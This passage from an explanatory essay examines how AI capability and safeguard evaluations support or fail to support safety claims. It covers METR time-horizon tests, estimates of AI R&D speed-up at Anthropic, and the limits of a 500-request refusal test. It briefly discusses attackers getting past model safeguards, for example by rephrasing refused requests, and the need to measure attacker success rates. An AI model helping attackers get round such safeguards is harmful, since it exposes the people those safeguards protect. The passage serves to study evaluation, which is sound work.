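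To support an inability claim, evaluators need tasks that the model fails, so they have to keep making harder ones. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the task set grew from 170 to 228, and that the number of tasks taking at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

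In November METR moved to harder tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

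Suppose a company promises extra precautions once a model's time horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of work. A test with tasks of up to 30 hours can show that a model with a two-hour horizon is far below that limit, because the model fails most of the long tasks. If a later model passes nearly all of them, its horizon is probably at least 30 hours, but the test can't distinguish a horizon of 40 hours from one of 400.

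Even a well-supported claim of this kind would soon be out of date for the company's newer models. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, the time needed to go from 30 hours to 160 would be

4 × log₂(160/30) = 9.7 months

Evaluators can still find failures on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

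These failures support narrower claims about what models can't do. They don't show that a model can't speed up AI research, because people could choose the questions and leave the coding and experiments to the model. Human grading makes large tests more expensive and makes the score depend partly on the graders' own standards.

Evaluators can instead examine how much models already help with real research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this from inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

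This evidence bears more directly on the real concern than a test score does, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A developer that can no longer claim its model lacks a dangerous ability can argue instead that its safeguards will prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, and that Fable's stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. A refusal by Fable therefore doesn't show that the underlying model lacks the ability. To support the release, Anthropic needs evidence that skilled people tried to get past Fable's safeguards and failed. One repeatable success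 would disprove a claim that the safeguards always work, but wouldn't necessarily disprove a claim that they stop most attackers. That weaker claim would need a measured success rate for attackers with a stated budget and level of skill.

### What the 500 requests support

Suppose the company has resolved the problems with its own test. All 500 replies arrived, two people read them and found nothing harmful, and the company tested the exact version, instructions and settings that it plans to release. The strongest claim it could then make is:

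> We sent this version of the model 500 direct requests for harmful help, once each and without tools. It did not help with any of them. If these requests are an independent and representative sample of direct requests, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful help is about 6 in 1,000.

The results would not support any of these claims:

- **"The model can't give harmful help."** The model refused, but nobody tried to overcome its refusals. It may know exactly how to answer.
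- **"Our safeguards prevent misuse."** The company tried none of the methods open to a real attacker, such as rephrasing a refused request.
- **"This version is safer than the last one, which gave two harmful replies."** If both versions had the same harm rate and the replies were independent, there would still be a 25% chance that both harmful replies came from the old version. The company would need a larger test to tell a real improvement from luck.
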